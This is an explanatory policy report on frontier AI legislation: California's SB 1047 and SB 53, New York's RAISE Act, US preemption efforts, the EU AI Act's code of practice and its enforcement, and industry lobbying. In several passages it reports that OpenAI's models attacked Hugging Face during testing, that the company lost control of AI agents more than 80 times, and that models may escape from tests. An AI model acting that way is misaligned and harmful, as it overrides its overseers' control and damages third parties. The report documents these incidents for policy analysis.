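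The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Before training a large model, a developer had to protect it from theft, build a way to shut it down, and write a plan for testing whether it could cause such harm. The developer could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. An auditor would check each year whether the developer had complied.

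In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations chair that it could not support the bill without large changes. It argued that nobody yet knew the best way to prevent an AI catastrophe, so a state agency might make companies follow the wrong practices. Anthropic had found its own safety policy ambiguous in many places when it first applied it to a product. Anthropic proposed that companies design and publish their own plans. A developer whose poor plan contributed to a catastrophe would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic said that AI developers, unlike laptop makers, can train their products to refuse to help a terrorist.

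Wiener made many of these changes in August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explained them as a response to companies, academics and open-source developers. The most important change limited lawsuits brought before any harm had occurred. Brookings attributed it to a request from Anthropic and judged that it made the bill much less protective. Other requests were not met until SB 53.

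| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Before any harm, act only on missing plans, false statements or imminent catastrophe | Civil penalties mostly limited to actual harm or an imminent threat | Penalties for not publishing or following a plan, not reporting, or making false statements |
| Create no new agency | Dropped the agency but kept a supervisory board | No new agency or board |
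| Drop checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing | Kept them | None |
| Allow 15 days for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days in most cases |
| Drop whistleblower duties for contractors | Reduced them | Contractors not covered |
| Let courts weigh the quality of a company's plan after a catastrophe | Included | Not included |

California law ended up close to Anthropic's position on five of these six points. The exception was the point Anthropic had called the core of its proposal, which was also the only one that would have made a company pay more after a disaster. This comparison may exaggerate Anthropic's influence, because other companies wanted many of the same changes.

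Anthropic gave the amended bill cautious support but was still worried about the state's power to set binding rules for auditors, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also backed the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it. Eight of California's members of Congress also opposed it, which was unusual for a state bill. A business coalition's letter, published by the technology trade association CCIA (2024), quoted Nancy Pelosi's view that SB 1047 was "well-intentioned but ill informed".

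Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules to rest on more evidence and to depend on how people used a model, such as whether it made critical decisions. He and the business coalition pointed to work by the US AI Safety Institute as a sign that the federal government was already dealing with the problem, but Trump revoked the executive order behind much of that work four months after the veto.

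### How SB 53 passed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. Its leaders were Li, who had opposed SB 1047, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, who has since joined Anthropic. In June 2025 they recommended a policy of "trust but verify", in which companies choose their own safety practices but have to disclose them. Wiener then added requirements for safety plans and incident reports to SB 53, which had mostly dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing centre. The state Senate had passed the bill 37–0 in May, before these additions, so that vote is weak evidence of support for the safety rules.

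The July version of the bill was stronger than the eventual law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), amendments would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The requirement stayed in the bill for about seven weeks. A California Legislature (2025) analysis lists 13 changes made in the weeks before the final vote. Besides dropping the audits, Wiener cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. He also let companies confidentially send the state summaries of the risks from models they used internally, instead of publishing the assessments. The bill became stricter in one respect, by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100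 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

It is only partly clear who obtained these changes. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations thanked Wiener for recent improvements, but still opposed the bill unless he changed it further. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. Anthropic had asked for contractors to be left out of SB 1047, but that doesn't show it made the same request in 2025. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises a late change that narrowed who could safely report a danger.

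Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September. It wrote that the law would formalise what it and many other companies already did, and that companies would not be tempted to disclose less in order to compete. The California Senate Rules Committee (2025) listed 48 other supporters, including the bill's three sponsors, which were Encode, Economic Security California Action and a newer AI safety group, the Secure AI Project. About a dozen of the 48 were AI safety groups, and others included the state's main union federation, the California Democratic Party and the children's group Common Sense Media. All eight listed opponents were business associations. OpenAI was not listed, though it had written to Newsom in August asking California to accept compliance with federal or European schemes instead.

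The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 7, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. His 2024 objections do not explain the change, since SB 53 also ignores small models and takes no account of how people use large ones. Its revenue threshold exempts even more developers, as the trade associations pointed out, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. But the bill was based on the report he had asked for, and it no longer let the state decide whether a company's precautions were good enough.

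### New York copies California

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, wrote New York's RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. It prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul took six months to decide on the bill. Transformer reported in December that she had proposed replacing almost all of it with California's text. The legislature's leaders agreed to a compromise that removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. Bores and Gounardes kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gained a small office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic said they supported the compromise. Technology investors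 later spent heavily to defeat Bores when he ran for Congress.

Hochul had a legal reason to copy California as well as a political one. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, noted that aligned rules in two large states could help both laws survive a federal challenge. Companies complain most about having to follow fifty different sets of rules, and this complaint is weaker if states agree. By October 2026, Illinois had also enacted a law based on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

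### California's law in use

SB 53 makes companies follow their own safety plans, so its effect depends heavily on how clearly they write them. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the group said OpenAI's plan therefore required safeguards that were missing. OpenAI replied that the plan required those safeguards only if a model could also work alone for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. Companies can also rewrite their plans. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and the law required it only to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

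The first severe test of the incident rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. State officials decided that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Late amendments to the bill help explain why. The July 2025 version required companies to report any loss of control that caused death, injury or property damage, but the final law covers property damage only in a catastrophe of more than $1 billion. SB 1047 would probably have covered the attack, because it counted a model's unrequested behaviour as an incident if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

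California has pursued OpenAI anyway. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. If those policies include its published framework, the company may also have violated SB 53.

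A broader reporting duty could have revealed more about the incidents in the complaint. According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every case. Under the July 2025 version of the bill, the company would have had 15 days to report any that damaged property.

California still has to settle much of how the law will work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) identifies open questions such as how detailed safety plans must be and how officials should sort incident reports. It argues that the state needs stronger outside testing and better information about serious incidents. The law's first regular public summary of incidents is due by January 2027 and will not name the companies.

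### The fight over preemption

Congress can preempt state laws by replacing them with a national standard, or by forbidding states to regulate something without setting any rules of its own. AI companies and investors have sought preemption because one permissive federal law would spare them from fighting bills in every state.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of Trump's main budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote a Senate version that tied the ban to federal money for broadband. An unusually broad group opposed the ban, including 40 state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors, unions, children's groups, musicians and populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon. AI safety groups including Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbied against it, and Dario Amodei criticised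 it in *The New York Times*.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had the most influence on the result. She negotiated a five-year version of the ban with Cruz that made exceptions for children's safety and for performers' voices and likenesses, then decided that it still didn't protect them enough. Without her, the ban no longer had enough support. On 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. This margin overstates how many senators had opposed the ban, because even Cruz voted to remove it once he had clearly lost.

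The AI safety community supplied lobbyists, letters and some of the arguments, but the reasons Blackburn gave were about children, creative workers and conservatives. Governors and attorneys general also had their own powers to defend. Most of the opposition to the ban would probably have formed without the safety groups. Those groups still benefited from the vote, because the ban could have made SB 53 and the RAISE Act, neither of which was law yet, unenforceable.

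Supporters of preemption tried again that November to add it to the annual defence bill. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), 36 attorneys general from both parties opposed the proposal, and Congress left it out.

On 11 December 2025 Trump turned to an executive order. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so he told federal agencies to pressure the states. The Justice Department was to sue over state AI laws. The Commerce Department was to identify burdensome ones and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. Two regulators were to look for ways to override the state laws. Bonta had already opposed a similar effort by one of them, the FCC (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*).

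Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules, with an exemption for those on child safety but not for those on catastrophic risk. Child safety advocates had evidently made their cause too politically risky to attack, which AI safety advocates had not managed to do.

The order has so far had little effect on the frontier safety laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order was issued. The Justice Department set up a litigation team in January 2026, and that spring the department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law. That law covers discrimination by AI systems and has little to do with catastrophic risk. The White House sent Congress its proposals for a national law in March. In November California was still applying SB 53. The order may have discouraged legislators elsewhere from proposing bills, but that would be hard to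 observe.

### Congress in 2026

Members of Congress have since proposed a wide range of federal rules, which differ most in who could stop a dangerous model. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most restrictive bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for it. The libertarian magazine *Reason* argued in November that the definition of these traits would make some of today's AI illegal. That month Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders again urged a pause and a ban.

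The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is much closer than any state law to what ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute have asked for. It shows that advocates have helped bring the idea of a ban into Congress, or at least that some members now think a ban is worth proposing. But Casar is a Democrat, Sanders is an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, and Republicans controlled both chambers in 2026. The bill has not become law.

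Another proposal has more powerful authors. Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for technology, has been working on a bill about catastrophic AI risks with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, who largely controls which bills reach the Senate floor. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported on 29 September that the three were still negotiating. That day Cruz blocked a bill by Senator Mark Warner because he thought it gave a new safety board and the Commerce Department too much power. He preferred a role for "independent judges" and said any federal standard must also deal with the patchwork of state laws.

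Meanwhile, Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

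The draft departed less from Anthropic's earlier position than the reaction suggested. In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic had already wanted the state to step in before any harm only over missing plans, false statements or an imminent catastrophe. But Anthropic argued then that the science was too young for prescriptive rules, and by October 2026 AI agents had attacked other companies and Amodei himself was asking for more government oversight. A court hearing is also a slow way to stop a model, and an official may be unable to prove that a catastrophe is imminent until it is too late. Anthropic could answer that judges would protect developers from a president who wanted to punish them for political reasons.

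None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all called for more government oversight in September, but Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", as ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, promised further deliberation but no legislation. Senator Josh Hawley, also a Republican, wanted mandatory testing before release.

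### Advocates or company acceptance

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require companies to publish their safety plans and report some incidents, but neither lets the state judge whether a model is safe enough to release. In both states, a legislator kept working on the bill after the governor had resisted a stronger version, and at least one frontier company said it could accept the final text.

Under current conditions, a safety bill may need a company's acceptance to pass, but that acceptance isn't enough. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though Musk, who owned xAI, supported it and Anthropic did so with reservations. In Washington in 2026, three chief executives supported federal oversight in general terms, but no law followed.

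The advocates' efforts do not explain the different results in California either, since Wiener wrote both bills and two of the three sponsors were the same. Between 2024 and 2025, the bill came to demand much less, the largest companies stopped opposing it in their own names, and the governor now had recommendations from his own report to carry out. These changes happened together, so comparing the two bills cannot show which mattered most. They are also connected, since companies had less reason to oppose a bill that mostly required what they already did.

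Advocates did more than companies to bring about SB 53. Newsom set up his expert group because he had vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53 was an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations, so the failed bill had more influence than its veto suggests. Without Wiener and the sponsors, California would probably not have had such a law in 2025, and New York would have had no text to copy. Companies had more influence over SB 53's contents. Wiener's office described it as turning companies' voluntary commitments into law, and most of the provisions that went beyond those commitments, such as audits, were dropped.

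Advocates face a harder choice in Congress. The largest American developers already have to obey California's law, so a federal law with the same duties would add little unless it gave someone the power to stop a model. If it also overrode state laws, advocates could no longer seek stronger rules from state legislatures, the only ones that have passed any of their bills.

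## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Advocates have yet to get a safety law through the US Congress, but the European Union has had one since 2024. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, including loss of control. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine these developers or order a model off the market. California and New York did not give their officials the power to order models off the market. Europe is the best counterexample to the claim that the AI safety community has had little influence, if the community helped bring about these rules and the rules change what companies do.

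### How general-purpose models entered the law

The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, regulated AI by its use. It set strict requirements for a system that sorted job applicants, but not for one that recommended films. A model such as GPT-3 had no single use, so the draft largely did not cover it. That year, the Future of Life Institute asked for the law to cover general-purpose systems, before most politicians had heard of them. EU governments, which share lawmaking power with the European Parliament, added these systems to their version of the law in December 2022 but left the details for the Commission to settle later.

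ChatGPT had come out a week earlier. In June 2023 Parliament voted 499 to 28 for a much stronger version, with duties for everyone who developed a "foundation model", its name for a large model that others can build on.

Companies had started lobbying before the vote. *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, but he took this back within days. After the vote, more than 150 executives signed *Open Letter EU AI Act*, which asked lawmakers to revise the draft to protect European competitiveness.

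The most effective opposition came from governments. Mistral, a Paris start-up founded in spring 2023, wanted the EU to regulate products rather than the models inside them. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was one of its advisers and shareholders. The German start-up Aleph Alpha also lobbied against rules for models. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The negotiations nearly collapsed, but Parliament and the governments reached a deal on 8 December.

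| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | AI Act as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to reduce risks | Developers of all foundation models | Nobody by law; developers follow codes of conduct | Developers of models with "systemic risk" |
| Outside experts | Must take part in testing | Not required | Not required, but the Commission can evaluate models |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from August 2026 |

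Under the compromise, most developers only have to document their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's executive order. When negotiators chose this number, probably only GPT-4 and one or two other models had exceeded it.

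Parliament therefore got binding rules, while the three governments got a much shorter list of covered companies and a long delay before fines. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of Parliament who had heard that lighter rules would protect a European rival to the American companies.

The law contains several things that safety groups asked for. It covers general-purpose systems, which the Future of Life Institute had wanted since 2021. It applies its strictest duties only to the most capable models, as The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, proposed in 2023. Its preamble also lists dangers that few people outside these groups were raising at the time, such as models that copy themselves and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent".

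But much of this would probably have happened without the safety groups. ChatGPT made it hard for Parliament to pass an AI law that ignored chatbots. Consumer groups and smaller European companies also wanted rules for models. The companies feared being held responsible for faults in models they had bought from others. The safety groups more likely influenced which dangers the law names than whether it covers general-purpose models.

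### What 97 meetings can show

They had this influence with far less access than companies had. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI between senior Commission officials and outsiders in 2023. Industry took part in 84 of them, including 10 with Google, while civil society took part in 12 and academics in one.

The count is good evidence of unequal access. Officials who hear from companies seven times as often as from civil society will know the companies' problems better, and may come to treat those problems as the normal ones. Small groups can't easily make up the difference because they have few staff to send.

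The meeting count is poor evidence of who won. The Commission published only its most senior officials' meetings, so the count misses conversations with the lower-ranking officials who draft most documents. It also doesn't show what anyone asked for, and it groups together companies with opposite interests. In 2023 Parliament and the national governments were negotiating over the Commission's draft, so the Commission no longer made the main decisions, and Mistral needed the French government's support more than the Commission's. Most importantly, industry had 87 percent of these meetings that year, yet the year ended with binding rules that much of the industry had opposed.

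### How a thousand people wrote a code

The Act requires developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but gives little detail on how. A code of practice provides that detail. Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the law, while those that refuse to sign have to show compliance in some other way.

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, opened the process to almost anyone with a relevant interest, and nearly 1,000 people joined in September 2024. They formed four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies. Thirteen independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the text. Yoshua Bengio chaired the safeguards group, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair of the governance group. This gave members of the AI safety community a direct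 role in writing the rules, which they have seldom had elsewhere.

The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and collected comments on each. Most participants sent written comments and asked questions through an online tool. Companies that develop models also had their own workshops with the chairs, which Corporate Europe Observatory criticized in its report *Coded for privileged access*. The AI Office had a practical reason for the workshops, since the companies would have to implement the code and knew most about their own testing. But civil society groups had no equivalent chance to respond to what the companies told the chairs.

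The list of risks that companies must always assess shows how the text changed.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | On the list | On the list | On the list |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | On the list | On the list | On the list |
| Loss of control | On the list | On the list | On the list |
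| Large-scale manipulation | On the list | On the list | On the list |
| AI that automates AI research | On the list | Off the list | Off the list |
| Large-scale discrimination | On the list | Optional | Off the list, but companies must check for risks to fundamental rights |

The third draft alarmed the law's negotiators. In Benifei and Artigas (2025), *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Parliament's lead negotiators and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the governments, insisted that developers had to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They asked Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, to reject a code that did not require this. The final version partly met their demand. Companies have to look for such risks in every model, but they decide for themselves whether the risks they find are systemic.

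Companies had argued throughout that the code demanded more than the Act did, and the American government wrote to the Commission opposing it in April 2025. The shorter list suits both, though the drafts do not show whose comments shortened it. It is clearer that some civil society groups fared better than others. Loss of control stayed on the list throughout, while discrimination, which worried many more organisations, was dropped. The safety community had fewer supporters, but more of the code's chairs came from it.

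The code also requires companies to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk before its release. Parliament had wanted outside evaluation, but the Act left it out. A company is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe and no more dangerous, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exemption could become a large loophole, because there are few such evaluators and companies judge who is qualified.

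Much of the rest resembles the safety frameworks that several companies had already published, so the code changed less for them than you might expect from its length. Unlike those frameworks, it requires companies to send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. It also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property.

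### Who signed

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code of practice. Microsoft also signed. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and rejected those on transparency and copyright. The leading Chinese developers did not sign.

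Every leading American developer except Meta accepted the safety chapter. As with SB 53, it may have required little beyond what they already did, but they may also have preferred a known standard to arguing with regulators case by case.

5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) noted that the group of members of Parliament who monitor the Act had strongly criticised the code.

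### Which rules the EU delayed

On 3 July 2025, a week before the final code came out, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year pause. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* (2025) reports that the pause would have covered the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. The Commission refused, and the duties for model developers took effect on schedule in August.

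In November, however, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules as part of a "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU technology law. It argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. More than 133 civil society organisations and experts had urged the Commission not to reopen the Act and had warned of weaker protections. Amnesty International's *Safeguard the AI Act* later concluded that protections had been weakened.

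The delay became law on 27 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*), six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started. According to the Council of the EU's *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules* (2026), rules for stand-alone systems, such as those that sort job applicants, will apply from December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Rules for AI built into products such as medical devices will apply from August 2028. The same law banned AI tools that create sexual images of real people without their consent, so child protection again did better than most other causes.

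ComplexDiscovery (2026) points out that the omnibus did not postpone the AI Office's power over model developers. The executives therefore got about two-thirds of the delay they wanted for stand-alone systems and none for general-purpose models. Safety groups had asked for the model rules to stay, but those rules were also easier to defend because they bind a handful of companies, most of them American, while the high-risk rules would have burdened thousands of European businesses. By the summer of 2026, Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face had also made it awkward to exempt the most powerful models.

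### The first months of enforcement

Until August 2026 the AI Office could only ask for cooperation. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk and impose fines. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists these powers article by article. The risks the Office can act on include loss of control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Companies generally have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

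The Office has few people for this. Virkkunen told Parliament that it employs more than 140 people, just over 40 of them in its safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The team that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

It can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës, who used to run The Future Society, is vice-chair. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Bengio, Anderljung, Miles Brundage and Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, among the members. About a dozen of the 60 have built their careers in AI safety, a far larger share than on the American advisory board where company leaders held most of the seats.

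The panel also has more power than that board had. It can issue an alert about a model by a simple majority, and the alert allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model or subject it to the stricter rules, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. The Commission still decides whether to act.

A separate Advisory Forum represents companies and civil society more broadly. Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, signed by dozens of organisations, protested that the Commission was setting up the forum too slowly and secretively. The forum did not hold its second meeting until November 2026.

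The powers took effect less than two weeks after news of the attack on Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to the outlet's earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts can be true if the notice came after the blog post. The European rules led to a notice about an incident that fell below California's reporting threshold.

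The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv reports that the office asked some of the most advanced developers how they protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores repeated requests can be fined.

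In September a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By then OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the office sent further questions about how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also wanted to know whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

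On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month. In its first four months with these powers, the Commission had not fined any model developer or withdrawn any model. That is not slow for a regulator, and companies have had to answer questions they could once have ignored. But the Commission has not yet shown that it would impose a large penalty on an American company while President Trump is threatening tariffs over European technology rules.

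In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and the Swiss group Pour Demain asked EU leaders to back every step the Act allows, up to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what companies report about their computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend largely on the companies' own declarations. Less publicly, CeSIA is also helping the AI Office develop tests for harmful manipulation.

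### What the Act leaves out

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing, and the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers quoted by Constantin think this puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the law covers models that escape from tests.

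The Commission took the view in its July 2025 guidelines that a model's life begins with its main training run, and that developers must manage systemic risks throughout that life. On this reading, a company that sells a model in Europe is also responsible for how it tested the model beforehand. The argument is weaker for a model that the company never sells there.

That gap matters more as companies withhold their strongest models from general release. Anthropic first gave Mythos only to selected partners, and because it had not put the model on the European market, the Act's rules for models arguably did not apply. A company could use such a model for months to speed up its own research before any European duty took effect. California's law is stronger here because its reporting duties also cover models used internally.

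The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU countries guard their control over defence, so safety groups had little chance of changing this. A government could therefore buy a model for its army that the Commission could bar from the civilian market.

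## Money, lobbyists and staff on each side

Drafting rules, briefing officials and commenting on proposals all take paid staff, and AI companies can afford many more staff than the AI safety community can. The companies have a very large lobbying advantage in Washington, but a smaller one in elections, where donors who want stricter AI rules outspent their opponents in the biggest AI contest of 2026.

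### What companies spend on lobbyists

Companies that lobby the US federal government have to report their spending every quarter. The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (October 2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million from July to September, 61 percent more than a year earlier. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

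The older technology companies spend more on lobbying. Meta reported about $24 million for 2024, and Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft each reported roughly $10 million to $20 million. These totals also cover lobbying on taxes, privacy and competition law, and the companies don't break them down by subject, so nobody can work out from them what the whole industry spends on AI lobbying.

Companies also lobby in different directions. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while business associations opposed it, and it supports limits on chip exports that Nvidia has lobbied against. Some of the $37 million therefore paid for lobbyists working against each other. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was oversimplifying when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". But a company that wants some regulation still lobbies over what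 the rules say, as Anthropic did with its draft bill.

The number of lobbyists also matters because, with so many people watching, safety advocates can't expect to pass a strong bill before the industry notices it. Jason Green-Lowe, who directed a small safety group called the Center for AI Policy, makes this argument using a figure of 299 corporate lobbyists. One lobbyist might miss a bill for months, but the chance that all 299 would miss it is practically zero. He agrees that a headcount is a poor measure of influence and would prefer to compare total budgets, but he doesn't have those figures for the companies.

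### How companies shape policy

Because most lobbying happens in private, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, uses interviews with people who had watched it. The 17 interviews took place in January and February 2024 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, staff of American think tanks and advocacy groups, and four people from European and British organisations. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a table of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

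| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would help China win an AI race |
| Direct advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding university labs |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of how a model was trained |
| Status | 7 | Officials who want to be close to a famous chief executive |
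| Influence on the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign money, invitations to speak |

One interviewee said companies prefer to argue about technical details, which officials and civil society groups know less about than the companies do. Another said elected officials feel they have to meet lobbyists because refusing would look like a snub.

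Some interviewees also counted voluntary safety policies, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as agenda-setting. One said that such announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. People in the AI safety community had helped to invent these policies, so the same announcement can be counted as influence by either the companies or the safety community.

Most interviewees worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, the kind of capture David Sacks later accused Anthropic of seeking. Most interviewees didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy. Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more alarmed. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they identified 249 instances of what they consider capture mechanisms, most often attempts to shape how people talk about AI, or violations and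 disputed readings of laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. They want policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency.

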